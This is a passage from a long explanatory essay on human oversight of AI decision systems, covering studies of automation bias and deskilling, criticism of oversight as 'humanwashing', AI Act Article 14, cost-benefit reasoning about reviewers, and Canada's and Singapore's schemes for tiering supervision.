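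It can also give her fewer cases to review. Suppose the improved software marks 100 of its 1,000 decisions as uncertain, and 8 of the 10 errors are among them. If she reviews only those 100, she corrects about 5 errors and wrongly changes about 2 correct decisions, which leaves 7 errors. Sterz and colleagues describe a method of this kind called conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has a single answer, the system uses it without human review. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. For certain tasks, this restriction made the joint decisions more accurate. The weakness of any such filter is that nobody reviews the errors that the software fails to mark as uncertain.

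### Having the power to act, and using it

How much power an overseer needs depends on the system. Sterz and colleagues think that a factory robot may need a stop button, while for a program that rates university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a rating and report problems to the developer. The overseer has no real power if the stop button is broken or if her colleagues routinely ignore her objections. She can also lack power because she has too little time, for instance if she can override an output only for a split second.

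An overseer with full formal powers may still not use them, or may use them badly. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done many sums or repaid a lot.

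A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "generic" AI system that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest got advice from a "fair" system that ignored both. The researchers told the two groups with AI advice which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, so the warning did not make them more sceptical. Professionals who decided alone had slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, but the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

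Gaudeul and colleagues describe the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Even when the system's overall grades clearly favoured an applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. They overrode the fair system partly to choose the kind of applicant they preferred. They ignored advice too often to benefit from its accuracy, but a biased system still influenced them enough that they passed on its bias.

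The professionals' pay depended on picking productive applicants, and nobody rewarded them for being fair. This may limit how far the experiment's findings apply to overseers whose task is to prevent discrimination, but most bank employees are probably in a similar position. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

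An organisation can discourage intervention without forbidding it. If the clerk has to write a report each time she rejects a recommendation but not when she approves one, approving is easier. If the bank counts how many applications she handles per hour, reading them carefully hurts her record. Conflicting duties can also discourage intervention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a recruiter who must invite the best candidates and also prevent unfairness. The recruiter's manager probably measures only one of these.

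### Losing the skill to oversee

The system that overseers supervise may also make them worse at their work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied this at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

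A fall of six percentage points within months is a serious warning, but the study was observational. Other things may also have changed, such as the patients or the doctors' workload, and it would take a randomised trial to separate their effects from the AI's.

Younger staff may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted developers had not worked significantly faster either. A quiz straight after a single session is weak evidence about years of work, but it tested the kind of understanding that supervisors of AI-written code will need.

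An organisation may not notice a loss of skill until the system fails, because the results look fine as long as the software works. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied an accounting firm whose employees had relied on automated functions for years, and found that both workers and managers can fail to notice the loss.

In the loan example, the reviewer who catches 60% of errors is useful when the software makes 50 mistakes per 1,000 decisions. If her catch rate falls below 38% from lack of practice and she still overturns 2% of correct decisions, she introduces more errors than she corrects, even if the software and her job description stay the same.

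The obvious way to maintain overseers' skills is to have them handle some cases without the system, as airline pilots practise flying by hand. But applicants in those cases may get worse decisions, and a hospital might find it hard to justify switching off a tool that finds tumours. Gaube and colleagues call for deliberate investment in training and for a discussion of which abilities are worth keeping. Losing a skill does no harm if nobody will ever need to take over the task again, but an organisation that argues this can't also cite its human overseer as a safeguard.

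### Oversight as an excuse for flawed systems

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), and he thinks such policies can do more harm than having none. He argues that they assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Because people mostly can't, the policies give false reassurance. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, he says they allow agencies to "adopt flawed algorithms and to shirk accountability" for the harm.

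The argument depends on what would happen without the reviewer. Suppose a public agency wants to use software that makes 50 errors per 1,000 decisions, and critics object. The agency adds a reviewer, which reduces the errors to 39, and the objections die down. If the critics had kept up the pressure, the agency might have improved the software until it made only 10. In that case, although the reviewer corrected more mistakes than she caused, adding her left applicants with 29 more errors than they would otherwise have had.

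Wilson and colleagues call the practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They say the term "human in the loop" implies safety but doesn't specify what the human does or whether it helps. The EU's data protection supervisor similarly warns that adding a human doesn't in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for a system's decisions (EDPS, 2025).

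Green's objection seems right about policies that require a human and nothing else, but it is weaker against oversight in general. The hotline staff recognised wrong scores, and people who were better than the AI at identifying birds improved on it considerably. An agency that could not point to a reviewer might also use its software without one instead of fixing or abandoning it, and applicants would then face all 50 errors. Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has said clearly what would make it effective.

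Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal before the agency could go ahead. This is more demanding than Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system but doesn't expressly require anyone to show by experiment that they do.

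### When the overseer takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish objects that when an automated system fails, the blame falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over what happened. She compares the people who supervise these systems to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, they protect the technology and the company behind it.

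A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, fits this description quite well. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. American accident investigators found that the car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact without recognising her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had done too little to counter the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

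The driver was partly to blame for watching a phone, which is different from merely being slow to react. But Uber had given one person a monotonous task that people predictably fail at, and had no adequate plan for that failure.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if she had causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control. These are also three of their four conditions for effective oversight, so an organisation that makes effective oversight impossible also removes the grounds for blaming the overseer. For example, a clerk who has only twenty seconds to review each application is responsible for little more than having accepted the job.

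Overseers seem to sense when they cannot make a difference. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than participants who had one. Their reaction is reasonable, but it is a safety problem because people who feel that nothing depends on them have little reason to pay attention.

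The AI Act places its oversight duties on developers and deployers, so a regulator would pursue the bank rather than the clerk. But the Act doesn't stop the bank from dismissing her after a scandal. A bank that wanted to treat her fairly would record in advance how much time, information and authority it had given her, which would protect her far better than a general promise of support.

### Better training, second opinions and institutional checks

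The most common reply to Green and Elish is that organisations should prepare overseers better. Training helps most when it includes the system's mistakes. According to Sterz and colleagues, people who encounter wrong outputs in training can become better at identifying them later, whereas a lecture on automation bias doesn't provide this practice. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job satisfaction, recommends designing the job so that overseers can see their contribution as meaningful and master their task. Making overseers answerable for their decisions can make them more attentive, but Sterz and colleagues caution that it may also make them afraid to override a system when they can't easily justify doing so.

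Adding a second reviewer is an older idea, and its effect depends on the rule for combining the two reviewers' views. A simple case is two reviewers like the one in the loan example, assumed to err independently.

| Rule | Errors left when software makes 50 | Errors left when software makes 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 10 |
| One reviewer | 39 | about 24 |
| Two reviewers, either can overturn | about 46 | about 41 |
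| Two reviewers, both must agree to overturn | about 32 | about 7 |

If either of two reviewers can overturn a decision, they find more errors than one reviewer would, but they also wrongly overturn almost twice as many correct decisions. If both must agree, they find fewer errors but overturn hardly any correct decisions, so their review helps even with the improved software. Real reviewers will not be independent, particularly if they learned the job from the same software, so the gain will be smaller.

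Article 14(5) contains a rule of this kind for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Each of them can therefore block action, which makes sense if detaining the wrong person is worse than missing the right one. But EU or national law can lift the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, areas where a false match can do the most damage.

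Gaube and colleagues want several layers of oversight, each with a different task. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear. Another looks at results over weeks and can have the system retrained, and a compliance officer checks whether the organisation is following the law. But more layers can mean that nobody feels responsible. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found this risk between its two official overseers.

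None of these measures is certain to work in a particular bank, so the remaining way to answer Green is to test the oversight itself. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine want the law to require such testing.

### Why compliance is hard to test

It is fairly easy to check whether a system keeps logs, but much harder to check whether somebody oversees it effectively. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect tests to fall somewhere between simple checklists and experiments with real overseers.

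A checklist might ask whether the overseer has been trained, has been told about automation bias and has a stop button. An auditor can check these things quickly, but the clerk with twenty seconds per application could pass on every count, and the bank would be certified. Adding more questions, such as how long a shift may last, would help somewhat, but Langer and colleagues see no natural end to the list.

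The bank could test the clerk by secretly mixing applications with known errors into her work and counting how many she catches. If she caught 12 out of 20, her estimated rate would be 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. That range includes 38%, the rate below which she does more harm than good. With 100 planted errors, the range would narrow to roughly 50% to 70%. The bank would also have to measure how often she overturns correct decisions, which takes many hundreds of cases because she does it so rarely.

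Planted errors also make mistakes more frequent than usual, which will probably make the clerk more alert. If the software normally makes 10 mistakes per 1,000 decisions and the bank adds 50, the test would probably overstate how well she does on an ordinary day. Adding only a few at a time avoids this, but the test might then take a year, and by that time the bank may have updated the software or hired somebody else. Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often an organisation would need to repeat such tests.

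For some decisions, nobody knows the right answer. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Fairness is even harder to judge, because it has several definitions and a system cannot satisfy them all at once. An overseer who corrects a decision under one definition may make it unfair under another.

The required skills also vary by setting. Langer and colleagues contrast autonomous vehicles, where an overseer may have to stay alert for hours, with hiring and credit scoring, where she may need training in ethical reasoning. A test that suits one job may be useless for another, and a small company is unlikely to have a psychologist who can design its own test.

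Standards bodies are supposed to turn Article 14 into something that auditors can apply. Without concrete standards, Langer and colleagues warn, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always explain afterwards why the one it chose was the best available. A company that wants to comply also can't be sure that it has done enough.

As a workable compromise, Langer and colleagues suggest using checklists everywhere and experiments where the checklist leaves doubt. Regulators could also start with figures that a deployer can easily collect, such as how long overseers spend on each case, how often they overrule the system and how often they are found to be right on later review or appeal. If the clerk has approved 15,000 recommendations at twenty seconds each, and applicants have won a third of their appeals, a regulator has little need for an experiment to judge the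 clerk's oversight.

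## Why some uses call for more supervision than others

Twenty seconds of a clerk's attention is far too little for a loan application, but more than a song recommendation needs. The expert group's 2019 guidelines state that organisations may need oversight "in varying degrees", depending on a system's application area and potential risk. They add that, all other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more extensive testing and the stricter governance it needs.

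The rule requires a bank that removes its loan officers to test its software more thoroughly, but the group does not say that a bank that hires more officers may test less. A manager with a fixed budget could easily read the rule as allowing this. The rule also applies only to comparisons between systems that are otherwise alike, so it doesn't determine whether an unsupervised music service needs more testing than a closely supervised parole program. Because it refers to the oversight that a human "can exercise", a clerk with twenty seconds per application should count as much less oversight than one with five minutes.

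### How the compensation rule changed

In its 2018 draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI said instead that the more autonomy an organisation gives a system, the more testing and governance the system needs. A footnote sorts autonomy into five levels, from systems that only react to inputs in ways their programmers coded to systems that have to understand the rules and conventions of some part of the world.

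The new wording matters for simple programs that work on a large scale. Suppose a benefits office uses a fixed formula to recalculate housing benefit for 40,000 households overnight. The formula has almost no autonomy, so the draft gives little reason for extra testing. The final version calls for a great deal of extra testing, because nobody can check 40,000 results before morning. That seems better, since a misplaced decimal point can leave a family without money for rent.

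The final rule also has a drawback, because a bank can hire a clerk to approve a system's results and then cite the clerk as a reason to test less. In the draft, hiring the clerk wouldn't lower the system's level of autonomy, which depends on the use case and how sophisticated the task is. To reject the bank's argument under the final rule, a regulator would have to find out how much oversight the clerk actually exercises, which may take one of the costly evaluations that Langer and colleagues describe.

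The group also dropped the draft's reference to timing. The draft calls for "more or earlier human intervention" depending on a system's impact on society, while the final phrase, "varying degrees", suggests only a difference in amount. If software is about to stop a family's benefit wrongly, an official's ten-minute review before the payment stops does far more good than the same review on appeal two months later. The draft also lets people who use a system at work depart from its recommendations, whereas in the final version whoever is in command decides how much discretion they have.

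The AI Act draws on both versions. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, oversight of a high-risk system must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Autonomy is again a separate factor alongside risk.

### Features that raise or lower the requirement

The expert group does not list every feature that matters, but it asks for particular attention to vulnerable people and to unequal relationships, such as between employer and worker. Article 7(2) of the AI Act lists factors to consider when deciding whether an additional use should count as high-risk. The part that Mishcon de Reya reproduces covers how intense a harm is, how many people it affects, whether they can realistically avoid the outcome, how much weaker they are than the deployer, and how easily the result can be corrected or reversed.

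Each pair of uses below differs mainly in one feature.

| Feature | Less supervision | More supervision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Recommending songs | Recommending a critical medical treatment | A bad song costs three minutes |
| Likelihood | Reading typed prescriptions | Reading handwritten prescriptions | Misreadings are equally dangerous but more frequent |
| Reversibility | Hiding a photograph in an archive | Deleting the only copy | Nobody can restore the deleted one |
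| Vulnerability | Giving budgeting tips to accountants | Giving the same tips to teenagers | Accountants will recognise bad advice |
| Imbalance of power | Advising a freelancer on which clients to accept | Advising an employer on whom to dismiss | The client can go elsewhere more easily than the worker |
| Speed | Planning next month's deliveries | Redirecting lorries minute by minute | A planner has weeks to notice a mistake |
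| Number of decisions | Sorting patients at one small clinic | Sorting patients at every hospital in a country | One fault repeats itself thousands of times |

These features can vary widely within a sector. Google's policy paper *Recommendations for Regulating AI* gives the example of facial recognition in policing, where using it to log officers in to their own systems carries very different risks from using it to pick out suspects in a crowd. Google also wants regulators to consider severity and likelihood together, so that both a catastrophic but very unlikely harm and a minor but very likely one can count as high-risk.

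Vulnerability and power matter partly because they affect who finds the mistakes. A company that receives a wrong tax assessment will have its accountant object, so the tax office can learn of many of its software's errors from complaints. A refugee who receives a wrong decision about housing may not know that she can object, or may be afraid to. The housing office therefore can't conclude from a lack of complaints that its software works well, and has to look for errors itself.

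Speed is the hardest feature to deal with because it makes supervision both more necessary and less feasible. A car's automatic emergency brake can save or kill people within a second, and a driver who had to approve each use would be too late. Google warns that handing control to a human in the middle of an automated process can create more serious risks than letting the process continue. In such cases people have to supervise the system beforehand, by limiting what it may do, or afterwards, by studying its records. A dangerous use therefore always calls for more safeguards, but these may not include more human review of individual decisions.

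### Whether testing can stand in for oversight

For a system like the emergency brake, the compensation rule calls for testing. Testing is a good substitute for a reviewer who looks for known kinds of mistake. A developer who worries that lending software misreads the incomes of self-employed people can run 10,000 of their past applications through it in an afternoon, which may be more than a loan officer sees in years.

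To be 95% sure that harmful errors occur less than once in 1,000 decisions, a developer needs about 3,000 test cases with no such errors. For a limit of one in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000. Even then, the result holds only if future cases resemble the test cases.

Tests often won't reveal errors that a person would notice. Suppose the government introduces a new kind of parental pay, and the software misreads its payslip code as unemployment benefit. All the test cases are older than the payslip code, so no number of them would have revealed the problem. An officer who saw "parental pay" on a payslip would probably wonder why the software had classed the applicant as unemployed.

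Under Article 14(2) of the AI Act, oversight aims in particular at risks that persist despite the other requirements for high-risk systems. Overseers must also be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" (Article 14(4)(a)). More testing leaves fewer risks for oversight to handle, but it can't deal with the ones that remain. The expert group seems to recognise this elsewhere in its guidelines, where it writes that traditional testing is not enough for AI systems and that developers must also monitor them in use. Google also thinks most failures will be unexpected.

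However, people also miss unexpected failures. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes the crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in 2021. The system that controls engine thrust malfunctioned, but the pilots were used to it working and did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. When the autopilot disengaged, they could no longer recover. An overseer might catch a failure that the tests missed, but the chance may be small after years without incident.

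Automatic limits can catch some failures that nobody foresaw, provided that someone foresaw their symptoms. For settings where mistakes could be extreme and hard to reverse, Google suggests strict guardrails that stop a system when its inputs or outputs leave a predefined safe range. Similarly, a bank could have its software pass all applications to loan officers whenever the daily share of refusals rises by a third. This limit would probably stop the software if the new payslip code affected hundreds of parents a day, but not if it affected three a week. The error would then come to light only if an officer read the file or a parent complained.

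Testing can therefore replace much of the routine checking for known errors. Limits and monitoring, the "stricter governance" half of the rule, can catch some of the unknown ones. An organisation that removes its overseers still has to accept rare errors of a kind nobody expected, which may be reasonable for small loans but is much harder to defend for parole decisions.

The compensation rule also has a practical weakness because the developer does most of the testing while the deployer decides how many overseers to keep. If a bank dismisses its loan officers, the software company should have tested its product more, but it may have finished testing years earlier. Htin would give developers a legal reason to test thoroughly from the start. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed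 a recognised standard for managing risk. This would help, but a company can follow such a standard carefully and still sell software that is unsafe without supervision.

### Whether regulators rely too much on human review

Google, which sells AI systems, advises regulators to be "wary of over-reliance on human oversight". It argues that review can slow a system down, expose private data to more people, and make decisions less accurate if the reviewers lack expertise or are more biased than the software. It also wants regulators to compare AI with what people achieve without it, not with perfection. If an imperfect system does better than current practice at a life-saving task, Google thinks it may be irresponsible not to use it. The company accepts human review for some uses, such as critical medical diagnoses that are not urgent.

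Much of this fits the evidence that reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct. But review also has a purpose besides accuracy, which is to give people a hearing. In its draft, the expert group asked for "due process by design", meaning a right to a human-centric appeal or review. UNESCO's Recommendation similarly calls for people to be able to put their case to a designated staff member who can correct the decision. A woman who loses her disability benefit may want to tell her side to somebody who has to listen and answer, even if the result stays the same. Most people would object if a court used software to convict them without a hearing, however accurate its verdicts were.

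Another example in the draft makes a similar point about remedies. If a system misreads a claim for medicine and wrongly refuses to reimburse it, money may be an adequate remedy. For discrimination, the group thought an explanation and an apology might be at least as important. An apology means little unless it comes from someone responsible for the decision, whereas software can pay a refund.

This reply to Google supports a hearing for people who want one, with an official who has the time and authority to change the result. It doesn't support having a clerk approve files in a back office, because a clerk who hears nobody does nothing for anyone's dignity. Google's objections hardly apply to such hearings. Google asks only that appeals have reasonable time limits and that reviewers be thoroughly trained. A bank could let well-tested software decide small loans and use the staff time it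 saves to hear the applicants who object.

When people must request a hearing, those who depend most on a decision may be the least able to contest it. A benefits office should therefore probably invite a claimant to respond before stopping a payment, whereas a bank that refuses a store card can wait for the customer to call.

### When a five-euro review pays for itself

Accuracy and cost still matter for reviews that are meant to prevent errors. Htin applies the Learned Hand formula, a test of negligence that takes its name from an American judge. Someone is negligent if the burden of a precaution (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the loss (*L*):

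*B* < *P* × *L*

For human review, *P* should be the probability that the review prevents a harm, because errors the reviewer misses still cause harm. Suppose a loan officer spends six minutes on each application and her time costs €50 an hour, so each review costs €5. The software makes one harmful error in 1,000 decisions, and she catches 60% of these errors. The probability that a review prevents a harm is therefore 0.001 × 0.6, or 0.0006. The review is worth its cost only if 0.0006 × *L* is more than €5, so the loss *L* must exceed about €8,300.

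For every 1,000 decisions, the bank spends €5,000 to prevent 0.6 harmful errors. If the officer also overturns some correct decisions, the threshold is higher.

If the bank wrongly refuses an applicant a €12,000 loan, she might borrow the money elsewhere at 10% interest instead of 6%. This would cost her about €1,400 more over five years, far less than €8,300, so on these figures the bank should not review every application. An error that kept a patient off work for a year would easily justify the €5.

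The threshold depends heavily on how often the software errs, how good the reviewer is and which cases she sees.

| Arrangement, at €5 per review | Loss above which review pays |
|---|---|
| All decisions; 1 harmful error in 1,000; she catches 60% | about €8,300 |
| The same, with 1 harmful error in 100 | about €830 |
| The same, with 1 harmful error in 10,000 | about €83,000 |
| 1 harmful error in 1,000; she catches 30% | about €16,700 |
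| 1 harmful error in 1,000; she catches 60%, but reviews only the tenth of decisions that the software marks as uncertain, which contains 80% of the errors | about €1,040 |

Under the last arrangement, even the €1,400 loss justifies a review. A bank that decides from the first row that it doesn't need reviewers may be giving them the wrong applications.

The number of decisions matters a great deal when errors have a common cause, but it doesn't affect the threshold when they are unrelated, because costs and benefits then grow together. Suppose the bank decides 250,000 applications a year and a single fault produces all 250 harmful errors. If officers review only the first 5,000 applications, at a cost of €25,000, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one error. If the developer can then repair the fault, the bank avoids nearly all the other errors for little more than €100 each.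 Reviewing a sample can therefore be worthwhile even when reviewing every application is not, but someone has to trace the error to its cause instead of just correcting the one decision.

Htin doubts that courts can apply the formula to AI without changing it, because the burden can be hard to define. For example, if a hospital uses software to find tumours that no doctor can see, the burden of having a doctor verify the result "effectively approaches infinity", so the hospital would never be negligent for omitting that check. This is true of checking the image by eye, but the hospital could take other precautions, such as testing a tissue sample before surgery.

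The probability is also hard to estimate, because AI systems fail in ways people struggle to foresee. Htin therefore wants deployers to report serious failures and near misses to a central database. Once the same failure had been reported often enough, a company could no longer call it unforeseeable. Insurers could also help, since a premium puts a price on the expected loss and gives a company a reason to adopt any precaution that costs less.

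The bank pays the €5 cost of a review, while the applicant bears most of the loss from a wrong refusal. A bank that considers only its own costs will therefore review too little, unless courts or regulators make it pay for the harm it causes others.

### What an organisation may not weigh

To use the formula, somebody has to express the loss in euros. If a benefits office wrongly withholds €300 from a single mother, the loss is below every threshold in the table, yet she may be unable to buy enough food that month. A rich couple who lose €20,000 because a bank wrongly refused them a mortgage may hardly notice. A formula that counts only money would protect the couple first. The office can also count hardship, but then somebody has to decide what value in euros to give to a month of hunger.

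Even this correction doesn't adequately protect some rights. Suppose a bank's software makes few errors, but nearly all of them affect applicants of one ethnic origin. The total loss might be too small to justify a review, but the bank can't defend discrimination by showing that preventing it would have cost more. The expert group holds that certain fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and can't be balanced against other interests. If an organisation finds no ethically acceptable trade-off, it should not go ahead with the system in that form. If a trade-off is acceptable, the group wants decision-makers to document their reasons, answer for the choice and keep reviewing it.

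More supervision doesn't help when a system violates dignity. Software that ranks workers by how often they go to the toilet is degrading even if an attentive overseer corrects every miscount. An organisation therefore may not use systems that violate absolute rights, but a cost comparison can help it decide how to supervise the others. However, the group gives no test for recognising an unacceptable trade-off, and an organisation that has already paid for a system has a reason to overlook one.

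UNESCO's Recommendation calls for "final human determination" where a decision is hard to reverse or may be a matter of life and death. It adds that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. The rule needs exceptions. An implanted defibrillator, for example, has to decide within seconds whether to shock a patient's heart, and the patient could die waiting for a doctor's approval. UNESCO accepts that people may choose to cede control in limited contexts, roughly as a cardiologist does when she programs the device.

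This limit is harder to apply where the machine is more accurate than the person. On difficult simulated cases, Microsoft's diagnostic system was right more than twice as often as the physicians. If a hospital with a similarly accurate system always let the physician overrule it, some patients might die of the physician's mistakes. The limit is easier to defend for decisions that depend on values. Whether a scan shows a tumour is a question of fact, and the hospital has good reason to rely on whichever is more accurate, the physician or the system. Whether to stop treating a dying patient, or who should get the last intensive care bed, also depends on what people owe one another. Developers can't test whether software decides such cases correctly, because there are no agreed right answers.

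## Three schemes that turn context into levels of supervision

A benefits office may accept that supervision should depend on context and still not know how much its own software needs. General guidance rarely settles this. The EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, wants formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low. This is little help to an office that doesn't know whether its software is high or low risk.

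Canada, Singapore and the EU have each published a more definite procedure. Canadian departments add up points, companies in Singapore place a possible harm on a grid, and EU law lists the uses that need oversight.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2020. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about clients or help officials make them. An administrative decision, such as stopping a benefit, is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which writes management rules for the federal government, last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into line, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian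 Public Sector*, a guide by the software company Button.

The level of supervision depends on an online questionnaire, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains. The procedure has four steps:

1. At the start of the design phase, the department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points.
2. It answers 41 questions about how it manages the risk, worth up to 77 points. If it earns at least 80% of these, it may deduct 15% from its risk score.
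3. The resulting percentage gives the level. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II to 50% and Level III to 75%, and anything higher is Level IV.
4. The department repeats the assessment before the system goes into use, and publishes the result.

The level then determines the department's duties to its clients. The table follows the draft of the 2025 amendment in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

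| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely effects | Little or none, brief | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Notice before the decision | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice | Notice that also leads to the published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works in general | Also individual reasons for anyone refused a benefit or service, or facing regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
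| Human involvement | None needed in single decisions; people check quality and can override | As Level I | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Outside review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The adopted text may differ in details. Button, for example, has deputy ministers approve Level II systems.

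The duties to inform and to supervise become stricter at different levels. The right to individual reasons begins at Level II, while the requirement that a human make the decision begins at Level III. A client refused by a Level II system may therefore receive reasons for a decision that no human made. This is defensible if the reasons help her object and there is someone to hear the objection. The draft also requires departments to make recourse timely, effective and easy to use.

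The 15% deduction resembles the expert group's compensation rule but works in the opposite direction. The group wanted more testing and governance where there is less oversight, while in Canada good governance can reduce the oversight a system needs. Suppose a system that decides on disability pensions scores 95 points, or 56%, which is Level III. If the department reports enough safeguards, the score falls to about 81 points, or 48%, which is Level II, and the system may decide alone. Safeguards that the department adds later don't change the level until it completes a new assessment.

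The weights are also debatable. Questions about data account for 55 of the 169 points, the system's impact on people for 52, and the type of decision for only 8. A system with the maximum score for impact and type of decision but no other points would score 60, or 36%, which would put it at Level II. No real system would score like this, since one with such grave effects would almost certainly use personal data too, but the example shows the problem with combining different concerns in one score. Sensitive data from many sources is a good reason for strong security, but having an official sign the final decision does nothing to prevent a leak. An irreversible decision is a good reason to involve an official even if the data are simple and harmless.

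### Two systems that Canada rated Level I

Published assessments show how departments use the questionnaire. The two below predate the 2025 amendment.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a model for unemployment benefits. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. About 300,000 such tasks arise each year, and during the pandemic there were more than 1.7 million. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the claims where it predicts no change and assign officers to the others.

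The system scored 30 points, which placed it at Level I. Eighteen of those points came from questions about data, and only one from the effect on people's economic interests. The department answered "no" when asked whether its clients were particularly vulnerable and whether the stakes were very high.

The low rating is defensible because the model handles only terminated or dormant claims, and officers check a random sample of those it closes and recalculate any claim a client asks about. Without the model, many of these claims would have stayed in the backlog.

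But the assessment also names the worst case, in which the model marks a claim as "no change" when the department owes the claimant more money. It reports that the model identifies unchanged claims correctly at a rate of 90%. If this means that one in ten closed claims was wrongly closed, some of those claimants are owed money. It could also mean that the model finds 90% of the claims that need no change, which would leave the number of wrongly closed claims unknown. A claimant can have the error corrected by asking, but the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no notice for Level I systems, so she would have had little reason to ask. The draft of the 2025 amendment extends notice to every level, which seems a clear improvement.

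The written justifications are weak. The department had to explain why the effects would be brief, why they would have little impact on people's rights, and why they would have little impact on people's dignity and privacy. It used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog for all three.

The second system is Knockri, a commercial product that conducts structured interviews and rates candidates' behaviour. The Secretariat that wrote the directive wanted to try it. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, interviewing 400 candidates in person would take more than 400 hours. Safeguards reduced the assessment's raw score from 33 points to 28, but both scores put the system at Level I.

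The planned supervision was much stricter than Level I requires. Staff would look at every candidate regardless of score, the score would be one of several inputs, and candidates could choose an interview with a human. However, these were the Secretariat's own plans for a pilot, and the Level I rating would have allowed Knockri to decide without direct human involvement.

### Singapore's grid

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Personal Data Protection Commission published the second edition of their *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* in January 2020. It is voluntary and addresses private companies. A company first settles what it hopes to gain from AI and what could go wrong. It then rates the probability and the severity of harm to the people affected, each as high or low, which gives a grid of four cells. With this in mind, it chooses among three degrees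 of human involvement:

- **Human in the loop:** the system only advises, and nothing happens until a human acts. The framework's example is a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses and makes the final decision.
- **Human over the loop:** a human monitors the system and can take over or adjust it as it runs, like a driver who departs from the route that a navigation system suggests.
- **Human out of the loop:** the system acts by itself, and nobody can override single decisions. The example is a program that recommends products.

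Singapore's terms are closer to Baum and Laux's than to the expert group's. For example, the officer who can stop a refusal letter before five o'clock is "over the loop" in Singapore's terms, because the letter goes out if she does nothing.

The framework gives the example of an online shop that recommends food. The harm would be an unwanted suggestion, which the customer can ignore. The severity is low, so the shop may leave humans out of the loop.

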